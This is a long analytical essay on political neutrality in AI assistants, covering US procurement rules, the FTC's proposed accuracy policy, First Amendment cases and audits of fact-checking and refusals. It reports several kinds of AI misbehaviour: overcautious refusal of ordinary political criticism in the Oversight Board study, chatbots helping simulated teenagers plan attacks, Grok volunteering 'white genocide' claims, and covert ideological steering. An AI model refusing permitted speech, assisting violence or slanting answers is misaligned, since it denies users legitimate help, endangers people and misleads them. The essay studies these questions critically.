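In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explained how to apply the order. The office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask a supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They may also ask for other information, such as the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding trade secrets such as the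 model's weights. Most of these requests are for documents, which officials can check without assessing the model's political leanings.

A purchasing regulation proposed in June 2026 is stricter in one respect, because its neutrality clause, as Szóka and colleagues quote it, omits the exception for judgements that users request or can see. An agency that wanted a one-sided speech for debating practice might be unsure whether its assistant was allowed to write one. The clause also no longer mentions diversity programmes.

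Governments have wide freedom to decide what they buy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the order may well be lawful as a purchasing rule, but they object to extending it to everyone else. The order could affect other users without a new law, because a developer may find it simpler to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate one for the government.

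### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would apply to the private market. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, meaning statements, omissions or practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her. The commission argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their assistants aim to give the best answers they can. In its view, consumers therefore expect accuracy, and a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological objective may be deceiving them.

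*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the Washington law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the theory covers only deliberate steering. False statements caused by a model's technical limits would not count, although a company could still get into trouble for lying about how often they occur. If OpenAI was right that nobody designed ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump in 2023, the policy presumably wouldn't cover that refusal either, no matter how unequal its effect.

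IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the FTC's acknowledgement that a user might ask for something deliberately inaccurate, for example as entertainment. The commission also accepts that a company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what users expect. Oddly, this could mean that an assistant like Arya complies by putting its politics on the front page, while a mainstream assistant with a slight, undisclosed tilt does not.

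The FTC's examples of improper steering mostly concern one side of politics. They include training a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and sacrificing accuracy for "equity". *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require deception, and points to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

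Critics have objected to nearly every step. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of neutrality without deciding for itself what is neutral. They recall that in 2004 the commission's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. They add that encyclopedias have made bolder promises than AI companies, such as the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 offer of knowledge free of political or religious bias "of any kind". They consider most of the AI slogans that the FTC cites to be puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague to be proved false. One example is xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".

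That objection is persuasive when a company's claim is a slogan, but less so when it is a specific number. If a developer said that its model had passed 94% of Anthropic's published pairs when it had passed only 60%, the FTC could rerun the test and show that the claim was false without deciding what balance means. The commission has already acted against a company over the advertised accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. But enforcing only precise claims would give companies a reason to stick to vague ones.

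Sayyed (2026), in a separate comment, welcomed the FTC's distinction between steering and technical error but disputed its idea of an implied promise. He also pointed out that disclosure weakens the argument against state laws, because a company that can adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers so can obey both governments without deceiving anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that the FTC's discussion of state law was so brief that it might mislead courts. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urged the commission to withdraw the whole statement.

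Disclosure also raises a constitutional problem. American law lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a list of ingredients. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a company's notice that it has put ideology above accuracy would be a statement of belief rather than fact. Szóka and colleagues add that companies make such choices because they believe the answers will be better. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

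The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would only state how the commission interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

### How far *Moody v. NetChoice* protects an assistant

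In 2021 Texas passed a law that barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views they expressed. Its supporters believed the platforms were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is itself expressing something, as a newspaper editor does. Texas wanted to correct the balance of opinion, but the Court wrote that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance".

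A law requiring assistants to praise two parties equally would seem to have the same defect. Proving that the assistants were slanted would not help the state, because the Court rejected correcting bias as a reason for controlling private speech.

The ruling settled less than its language suggests. The Court sent the cases over the Texas law and a similar Florida law back to the lower courts, without striking down either law, because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Alito called the majority's discussion of the platforms' feeds nonbinding. The majority also expressly left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do.

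It is also unclear whether an assistant's answers count as anyone's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what that means. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. By contrast, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite decisions that protect search results and video games, whose content also depends on what the user does. They add that users have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it.

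The developer's claim is probably strongest for rules it has written down. Anthropic chose to have Claude withhold its opinions on abortion, and a state that ordered Claude to give them would override a decision people made about expression. The claim is weaker for a pattern that nobody chose and that the company calls a mistake, such as the refusal to praise Trump. But a law against such mistakes would still require officials to decide which answers were unbalanced, and they have little latitude to do that under *Moody*.

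Britain, where the First Amendment does not apply, requires broadcasters to present news with due impartiality and could try to impose a similar duty on AI assistants.

### The Missouri letters

Officials can pressure a developer without passing a law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. According to his letters, three chatbots ranked Trump last and one declined to answer. Bailey suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on whether they had deliberately shaped such answers. Microsoft received a letter even though, according to press reports, its chatbot was the one that declined.

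The rankings are very weak evidence of bias, because somebody has to come last in a list of five and any president's supporters could make the same complaint. A fair test would have repeated the question, varied the subject and asked the models for their criteria. Bailey judged the chatbots only by the result. The only results certain to satisfy him were a higher place for Trump or no ranking at all, though giving no ranking would not have protected Microsoft.

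A company that responded by quietly moving Trump up the list would risk violating the FTC's proposed policy. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC's examples of conduct that may deceive consumers include changes made in response to political or public pressure.

Missouri had recently taken the opposite side in a similar dispute. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the state accused the Biden administration of illegally pressing social media companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. A demand for records backed by the threat of a lawsuit over a political opinion comes close to coercion, though a request alone is not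 necessarily coercion. A 2026 bill from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would let AI companies sue federal officials, but not state attorneys general, who coerce them into changing what their systems generate.

### Whether a government can judge neutrality

Bailey was a Republican official objecting to an opinion about a Republican president. Any government that polices political balance has a similar conflict of interest, because it is one of the political actors that assistants discuss. Having five members drawn from both parties is supposed to partly insulate the FTC from this conflict. Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for Woke AI* reports that Trump fired both of its Democrats in March 2025, leaving two Republicans. They approved the proposed statement 2–0.

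Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation predict that the FTC would enforce its policy selectively. They note that the administration took no action against xAI after Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, or after it called itself "MechaHitler". But Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and in February 2026 ordered agencies to stop using its products. This contrast suggests that the FTC might enforce its policy selectively but does not prove that it would, because the dispute with Anthropic was largely about military use of Claude. The $200 million defence contract that the critics cite as a favour to xAI was also one of four, and the others went to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

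Their examples about facts are more troubling. The White House maintains that the 2020 election was "rigged and stolen", and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. An assistant that answers questions about the election and vaccines correctly contradicts the government that would judge its accuracy.

A future administration could use the same powers against its own opponents, for example by declaring that a model's answers on climate change suppress accuracy. American conservatives once made this argument themselves. Until 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air opposing views on them. Shortly before its repeal, Democrats in Congress passed a bill to write it into law. President Reagan vetoed the bill, and Szóka and colleagues quote his warning that regulation could not cure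 a biased press.

An independent regulator would reduce the conflict of interest. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's impartiality rules, operates at arm's length from ministers. But Ofcom judges programmes that anyone can watch, while a regulator of assistants would have to sample private conversations or write its own test prompts. If it wrote prompts, it would have to make the same choices as an auditor about which politicians to pair, and it could fine companies that disagreed with those choices.

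Governments can help without making those choices. They can prosecute a company that invents its test scores, and enforce competition law so that users have more assistants to choose from. They may also be able to require developers to publish the instructions they give their models. An official can check that the published instructions match those in use without deciding whether they are fair.

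## One factual standard, unequal results

An assistant that corrects false statements will correct some politicians more often than others, because some say false things more often. In legal terms this is a disparate impact, and accuracy is its justification. That is a good justification, because a user who asks whether a claim is true wants the answer regardless of who made the claim. But a developer can offer the same justification for an assistant that is simply harder on one side.

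### Ten false claims and twenty

Suppose two politicians, Ames and Bell, each make 100 factual claims. Ten of Ames's are false and 20 of Bell's are. An assistant that makes no mistakes will correct Ames 10 times and Bell 20 times. If Bell's supporters demand equal numbers, the assistant can meet that demand by ignoring 10 of Bell's false claims, inventing faults in 10 of Ames's true ones, or doing some of each, but any of these would leave users worse informed.

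Real assistants make mistakes. Suppose this one catches every false claim but sometimes flags a true one as well:

corrections = false claims + (true claims × share wrongly flagged)

| | False claims: Ames, Bell | True claims wrongly flagged: Ames, Bell | Corrections: Ames, Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the records differ | 10, 20 | 0 of 90, 0 of 80 | 10, 20 |
| Only the errors differ | 10, 10 | 0 of 90, 10 of 90 | 10, 20 |
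| Both differ | 10, 20 | 0 of 90, 8 of 80 | 10, 28 |
| The differences cancel out | 10, 20 | 10 of 90, 0 of 80 | 20, 20 |

The first two rows have the same counts, but Bell has good grounds for complaint only in the second. In the last row, the counts are equal, but the assistant treats Ames unfairly.

To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs independent verdicts on a sample of claims, including claims the assistant didn't flag. She can then calculate what share of each politician's true claims the assistant flagged and what share of the false ones it missed. She would need nearly 600 true claims from each politician to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 5%.

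The share of true claims the assistant flags is a better measure of bias than the share of its corrections that are wrong, because the first doesn't depend on how many false claims the politician made. Reviewing only the corrections takes less work, but it can mislead. If the assistant wrongly flags 10% of true claims on both sides, Ames gets 10 deserved corrections and 9 undeserved ones, while Bell gets 20 and 8. So 47% of Ames's corrections are mistaken, against 29% of Bell's, and the assistant looks biased against the more truthful politician although it has treated both alike.

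### Suspensions from Twitter

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of this problem that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

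The researchers then looked at which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. Because critics might suspect the fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

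The study doesn't establish that one ratio completely explains the other, although they are close enough to suggest it. It shows that the groups behaved differently, but it did not measure how often Twitter suspended people by mistake. Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons. In January 2021 it removed more than 70,000 for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, and most of their owners were presumably Trump supporters. Mosleh and his colleagues conclude only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction. David Rand, one of the five researchers, said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

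### Community Notes

An unreliable site may publish a true story, so site ratings are a rough guide to the accuracy of what people share. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined individual posts instead. It used Community Notes, which users of X (formerly Twitter) write to correct each other's posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, a requirement known as bridging.

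Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes on English-language posts by people whom the researchers could classify as Republicans or Democrats. Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be approved (10.4% against 6.8%). Together, these differences gave Republicans' posts 2.3 times as many approved notes (13,658 against 5,911).

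In a random sample of 474,394 posts, the researchers found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans even after Elon Musk bought the company, so posting volume doesn't explain why Republicans got more notes. The gap also grew once raters from both sides voted. It should have shrunk if Democratic volunteers had been hunting for Republican mistakes, so that doesn't seem to be the explanation either.

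The approval rate in the second stage is weaker evidence than the total number of approved notes. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 were approved. Many frivolous proposals like these lower a party's approval rate without making its posts more accurate, but they add little to the number of approved notes. That number is also imperfect, because widely read posts attract more scrutiny and the random sample measured how much each side posted, not how many people read those posts.

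### Who picks the claims, and who judges them

Ames and Bell had every claim checked. In practice, somebody chooses which claims to check, and a checker who examines twice as many of one side's claims will find twice as many falsehoods even if both sides are equally accurate. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of 1.67 million fact-checking requests to two AI assistants on X, found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. A raw count of the assistants' corrections would therefore exaggerate any difference between the parties.

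Fact-checkers also select what to publish by its verdict. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite figures showing that only 11% of verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and 29% from its rival Snopes were "true" or "mostly true". Community Notes cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate, though volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. A politician whose true statements people constantly doubt gets no credit for them in such a record. Assistants can do better because they answer whatever users ask. In early 2026, Grok judged 51.4% of the doubted posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true.

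Balanced panels prevent one camp from supplying all the judges, but they can still make mistakes that both camps share, such as distrusting a good newspaper that neither has heard of. A rule that requires agreement between the camps also can't settle claims on which they disagree. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, based on more than a year of Community Notes data, concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit its effectiveness on polarising content. If one party's falsehoods are more bitterly disputed than the other's, bridging will miss more of them.

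Balance also requires knowing what the sides are. According to *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025), X developed the system in the United States, where a single left–right scale describes most disagreement, and researchers have hardly studied how well the system suits other countries.

Even so, fact-checkers, lay panels and raters with opposing politics all found more misinformation on the American right in these years. Because these groups have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the finding fairly secure for the people and period studied, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve a particular Republican.

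### False balance and due weight

Journalists use the term "false balance" for reports that present two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Climate change is the standard example. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists had largely agreed on the human contribution. In 2018 Ofcom ruled against the BBC because a radio interviewer had not sufficiently challenged Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, when he wrongly said that world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade.

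Under Wikipedia's "due weight" policy, an article should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many people hold it. A minority view with serious supporters gets some space, but a view held by a tiny minority may get none, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't discuss whether the planet is flat.

An assistant following this rule would tell a user that vaccines do not cause autism and explain how researchers know. Giving each side an equal paragraph would be false balance here, although that format did best on questions of value in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

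The weakness of due weight is that whoever decides which sources are reliable can settle an argument by doing so. Experts and platforms can also treat a question as settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when American intelligence agencies were ordered to look again at whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

Many political statements mix factual claims with causal claims and judgements. Suppose an opposition leader says that violent crime has risen by 12% under this government, that cuts to the police caused the rise, and that ministers have abandoned ordinary people. An assistant can check the first claim, though police records and victim surveys may give different answers. It can report the evidence on what caused the rise, though that evidence is likely to be mixed. It should not correct the third claim,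 which is a judgement.

Professionals disagree about where to draw these lines. Wack and Warren report that three fact-checkers agreed only 59.3% of the time when rating 188 posts that X users had asked an AI assistant about. A single factual standard therefore needs to specify how certain the assistant must be before it calls a statement false.

### Loaded questions about German parties

A loaded question takes something for granted, and an assistant that answers without challenging it may confirm a falsehood. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models 882 such questions in German. One was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU alliance wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, a position the alliance does not hold. The researchers took the parties' true positions from the 2024 European election edition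 of the Wahl-O-Mat, a public voting guide.

GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, rejected the false premise in 38% of its answers and accepted it in 41%. The rate differed greatly by party. The researchers also tested what GPT-4o knew, by asking about each position directly six times. Working back from the percentages in their appendix gives the second column below, the share of questions for which it got all six right:

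| Party | Answers rejecting the false premise | Questions where GPT-4o knew the position | Of those, premise rejected all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 69% | 57% |
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 49% | 52% |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | 26.1% | 26% | 46% |
| SPD (centre left) | 26.0% | 31% | 50% |

Much of the difference in the first column comes from the information GPT-4o had about each party's positions, although it looks like hostility to the AfD. Overall, GPT-4o rejected the premise all three times for 44% of questions about the AfD and 17% of those about the CDU/CSU, a gap of 27 points. The gap was 11 points on questions where it had correct information about the party's position.

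Knowledge doesn't fully explain the differences between parties. Where GPT-4o had little knowledge, it still rejected a quarter of the AfD premises all three times, compared with 8% for the CDU/CSU and none for the other two parties. That quarter is only six questions, however. Lachenmaier and colleagues leave open whether the model was biased against the AfD or had reproduced a human habit of challenging claims about controversial parties. The second explanation would also fit Die Linke's second place.

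Calling the AfD the victim is also odd, because each false premise misstated a party's own policy. Correcting it helped the party as well as the voter, and GPT-4o corrected false premises about the two centrist parties least often. The complaint would be stronger if GPT-4o also rejected true statements about the AfD more often, but the researchers did not analyse the answers they collected to questions with true premises.

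### Audits of assistants as fact-checkers

Keeping a claim the same and changing only its speaker is the cleanest way to separate the speaker's record from the checker's error. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) did this in *From Leniency to Suspicion* with 800 PolitiFact claims and seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They attributed each claim to an invented person and changed only the person's job, for example from line cook to accountant. None of the models judged claims more harshly when the speaker had a lower-status job, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged those claims slightly more leniently. Changing the speaker's party instead of their job would test directly for political error.

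All seven models gave a new claim less credence when the poster's profile mentioned two earlier false posts. Six of them raised their estimate that the claim was false by 1.3 to 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (the researchers measured GPT-4o differently). A bad record is relevant if the model has no other evidence. But an assistant that gives Bell's new claims less credence because of his old ones will wrongly flag more of his true statements than it would for someone with a better record. If it can look a claim up, it should judge the claim by the evidence it finds instead of relying on his record.

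*@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity rated Republicans' posts on X as inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Because the two products come from rival companies, their similar results are some evidence of a real difference in accuracy, though both could share a slant. They were also unreliable on individual posts. Their ratings of the same post agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

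A model's accuracy in checking political claims depends heavily on what it reads before it answers. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, now outdated, to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Standard models working from memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1, and web search helped only moderately. Giving them summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score to 0.90, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the one that matched the claim.

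The models with web search disproportionately cited sites that Democrats had shared on Twitter. That doesn't make the sites inaccurate, but if they examine Republicans' claims more closely than Democrats', an assistant that relies on them will miss more of the Democrats' mistakes.

Poor sourcing remains a problem in newer products. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that imitated a local newspaper, and only one answer included a note that a site was partisan.

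### Truthfulness and political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT found signs that training a model to be truthful might also move it to the left, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They studied reward models, which score text so that developers can train other models to produce more of what scores well. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as school science and encyclopedia facts, after removing anything political. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. The lean was strong on labour unions, but it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

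This does not show that left-wing views are closer to the truth. The paired statements were political positions written by GPT-3.5, and learning some chemistry gives a model no better reason to favour unions. The researchers checked whether false statements and right-wing ones happened to share quirks of wording. That seemed to explain the result for one of the four collections, but they could not explain the results for the other three.

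Later work has made the finding harder to interpret. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models sat near the political centre and that training them to follow instructions moved them left, while size made little difference. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reported that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that questionnaire, but whether the training data was political made no clear difference. If so, the shift Fulay and colleagues saw may have had little to do with truth. The questionnaire is also a poor instrument because, as Törnberg and Schimmel point out, its questions are not balanced between left and right.

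Whatever the cause, being accurate about facts does not justify favoring one side on questions of value. For example, an assistant that correctly says the climate is warming is not thereby justified in favoring a carbon tax over nuclear subsidies.

### Reason or pretext

A developer can fairly answer a complaint about unequal corrections by saying that the facts differ if:

- it can list the claims that the assistant corrected, with the evidence against each
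- it set the standard for calling something false before it knew whom the standard would affect
- the comparison uses claims that nobody chose for their politics, such as a random sample
- independent reviewers find that the assistant wrongly flags true claims, and misses false ones, at similar rates for each side
- the verdict on a claim stays the same when an auditor attributes it to the other side

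The reason also has to match the treatment. Bell's 20 false claims justify 20 corrections, but not a caveat on his 80 true ones, a colder tone in his profile or a refusal to write him a birthday poem. Similarly, Trump's false statements would not have justified ChatGPT's refusal to praise him in 2023, because it could have written an admiring poem without repeating any of them.

Taking one side's words more literally than the other's is another sign of pretext. If both leaders say their opponents are "destroying the country", and the assistant fact-checks one but treats the other's words as rhetoric, it is applying two standards. A developer also applies two standards if it uses a statistic about an individual's party to excuse its assistant's suspicion of him. The examples in the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy are mostly one-sided, which raises a similar doubt.

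An auditor can also check whether the assistant's corrections change when Bell's record does. If Bell makes only 10 false claims next year, the assistant should correct him about half as often. If it still corrects him 20 times, his record does not explain the other 10 corrections.

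## Harm as a reason for treating political actors differently

Accuracy cannot explain why an assistant writes a protest slogan or a rude limerick about one politician but refuses to write one about another. The usual defence is that an assistant may refuse to write something about one political actor that it would write about another if doing so would cause more harm.

Set out in full, the harm-based rationale has five premises:

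1. The response would cause serious harm.
2. Refusing would make that harm less likely.
3. The risk differs between the two actors, for a reason other than their viewpoint.
4. No milder response would reduce the risk enough.
5. The loss to speech is smaller than the harm prevented.

Most of this argument restates the proportionality test and could justify refusing a request about anybody. Only the premise that the risk differs can justify treating political actors differently. Without that premise, the assistant should write both texts or neither, however dangerous they are.

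### Incitement, fakes and false accusations

A leaflet urging a crowd to burn down a minister's house could get someone killed, and adding a warning label would not make it acceptable. Assistants have often been too willing to help with violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran in late 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, including political assassinations, and eight of ten chatbots were willing to assist.

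The seriousness of the harm isn't a reason to treat targets differently, though. A backbencher without bodyguards is easier to attack than a president, but an assistant shouldn't help anyone attack either of them.

Treating political figures differently is easier to defend when the same words mean different things in different places. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) mentions a slogan that Iranian protesters used against Ali Khamenei, then their supreme leader. It literally wishes him dead, but protesters commonly used it to mean "down with Khamenei". The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, overturned the company's decision to remove it. An assistant could reasonably put that slogan on a banner for Iranians and still refuse to write "death to" a British MP, because the phrase isn't a customary chant in Britain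 and attackers have murdered two MPs there since 2016.

The risk from realistic impersonation depends heavily on timing. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, Democrats received automated phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A developer could cite this as a reason to have its model refuse to fabricate realistic statements by candidates shortly before a vote, while allowing them for politicians who face no election. But such a rule should cover every candidate, not only Biden, because any of them could be impersonated next.

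A false accusation harms the accused politician and misleads voters, whatever the politician's party. If a court has convicted one minister of taking bribes and there is no evidence against another, an assistant can call the first corrupt and refuse to say the same of the second.

A politician who threatens to sue is a harder case. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, threatened OpenAI with a defamation claim because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to print his name. Statements about Hood were riskier than statements about other mayors for a reason unrelated to his politics, but much of that risk was legal risk to OpenAI. A developer that gives extra protection to anyone who threatens to sue will favour politicians with expensive lawyers. Blocking only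 the false claim about bribery would have been milder than blocking his name, and would have let voters ask about the rest of his record.

### Danger to the person who asks

In Thailand, insulting the king is punishable by three to 15 years in prison. A student who prints a flyer against him therefore faces a risk that a student in Britain would not face for printing one against King Charles. The premise that the risk differs looks well supported here because the two countries have different laws.

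Harm is a weaker reason for treating political actors differently than it looks, because the Thai law punishes criticism of the king but not praise. A rule based on the risk of harm will therefore block criticism and permit praise, even if its author cares only about safety. The harm from a flyer criticizing the king would also come from the state rather than the flyer itself, and the most likely victim is the person who asked for the flyer.

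American employment law distinguishes between risks to oneself and risks to others. Johnson Controls, a battery maker, barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove they were infertile, saying it wanted to protect any children they might have. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled against the company and left the decision to the women. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), however, the Court let Alabama exclude women from some guard jobs in its violent maximum-security prisons for men, because it thought attacks on them would also endanger inmates and other staff. The distinction is sound, although the Court's assumptions about women guards are outdated.

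By the same reasoning, an assistant has a weak case for refusing to help a protester for her own good, because she probably knows more about the local police than it does. It has a much stronger case for refusing if she says she'll slip her flyers into strangers' bags.

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board tested whether models refuse more often where governments punish criticism. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request, all in English, to ten models from six companies. Two were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The other two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

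The researchers chose ten places and four targets in each: an office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers ran 14,000 queries, including five repetitions of each, and received 13,524 responses. A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, with flyers that praised their target or were neutral counted as refusals. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

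The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert 2026, American Enterprise Institute) gives the refusal rate for China as 45%. Overall, the models fulfilled 86% of requests about the permissive places and 66% of those about the restrictive ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, just below the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule.

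The odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, after allowing for differences between models, countries and targets. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

The average also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places | Ratio of fulfilment rates |
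|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Figures for individual models are worth checking against the study's text before quoting them. A separate breakdown for Taiwan lists refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text. The numbers match if the breakdown has swapped the labels for Gemini and DeepSeek, and also the labels for the two GPT-5 models.

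Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.2 showed practically no gap, but the first two fulfilled every request, while GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter wherever the target was. Claude Opus 4.1 refused more often, turning down 47.5% of requests even when they were about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US.

Taiwan was the exception among the permissive places. On average, the ten models refused about 24% of requests about Taiwan and 11% of requests about the other four places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of requests about the other four. Danger to protesters cannot explain this, because people in Taiwan criticise their president freely. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to the dispute with China as sensitive, but the study did not test that.

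No comparable gap appeared for violence. The models refused 94% of those requests for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, which is roughly the pattern the harm argument supports. Grok 4 Fast was an outlier, refusing 89% for restrictive places but only 61% for permissive ones. There is no obvious safety reason for a model to write violent material more readily about the leaders of democracies.

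Models declined to give opinions equally often for restrictive and permissive countries, at 41%. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. Of the 232 responses advising against it there, 133 mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. This fits a concern for the user's safety, but DeepSeek's answers fit it less well. DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them. DeepSeek-R1 sided with the authorities in 84% of its opinions about China but only 2% of those about Turkey, where protesters also risk prison.

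Freedom House, an American monitoring group, rates all five restrictive countries in the study "not free", so the researchers cannot separate the effect of these countries' speech laws from everything else that models have learned about authoritarian governments. They used developer interfaces with the cloud providers' safety filters off, so consumer apps may behave differently. The rates describe March 2026, and developers have since superseded the tested models. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, but it had no role in the research, and its Llama model did not do well.

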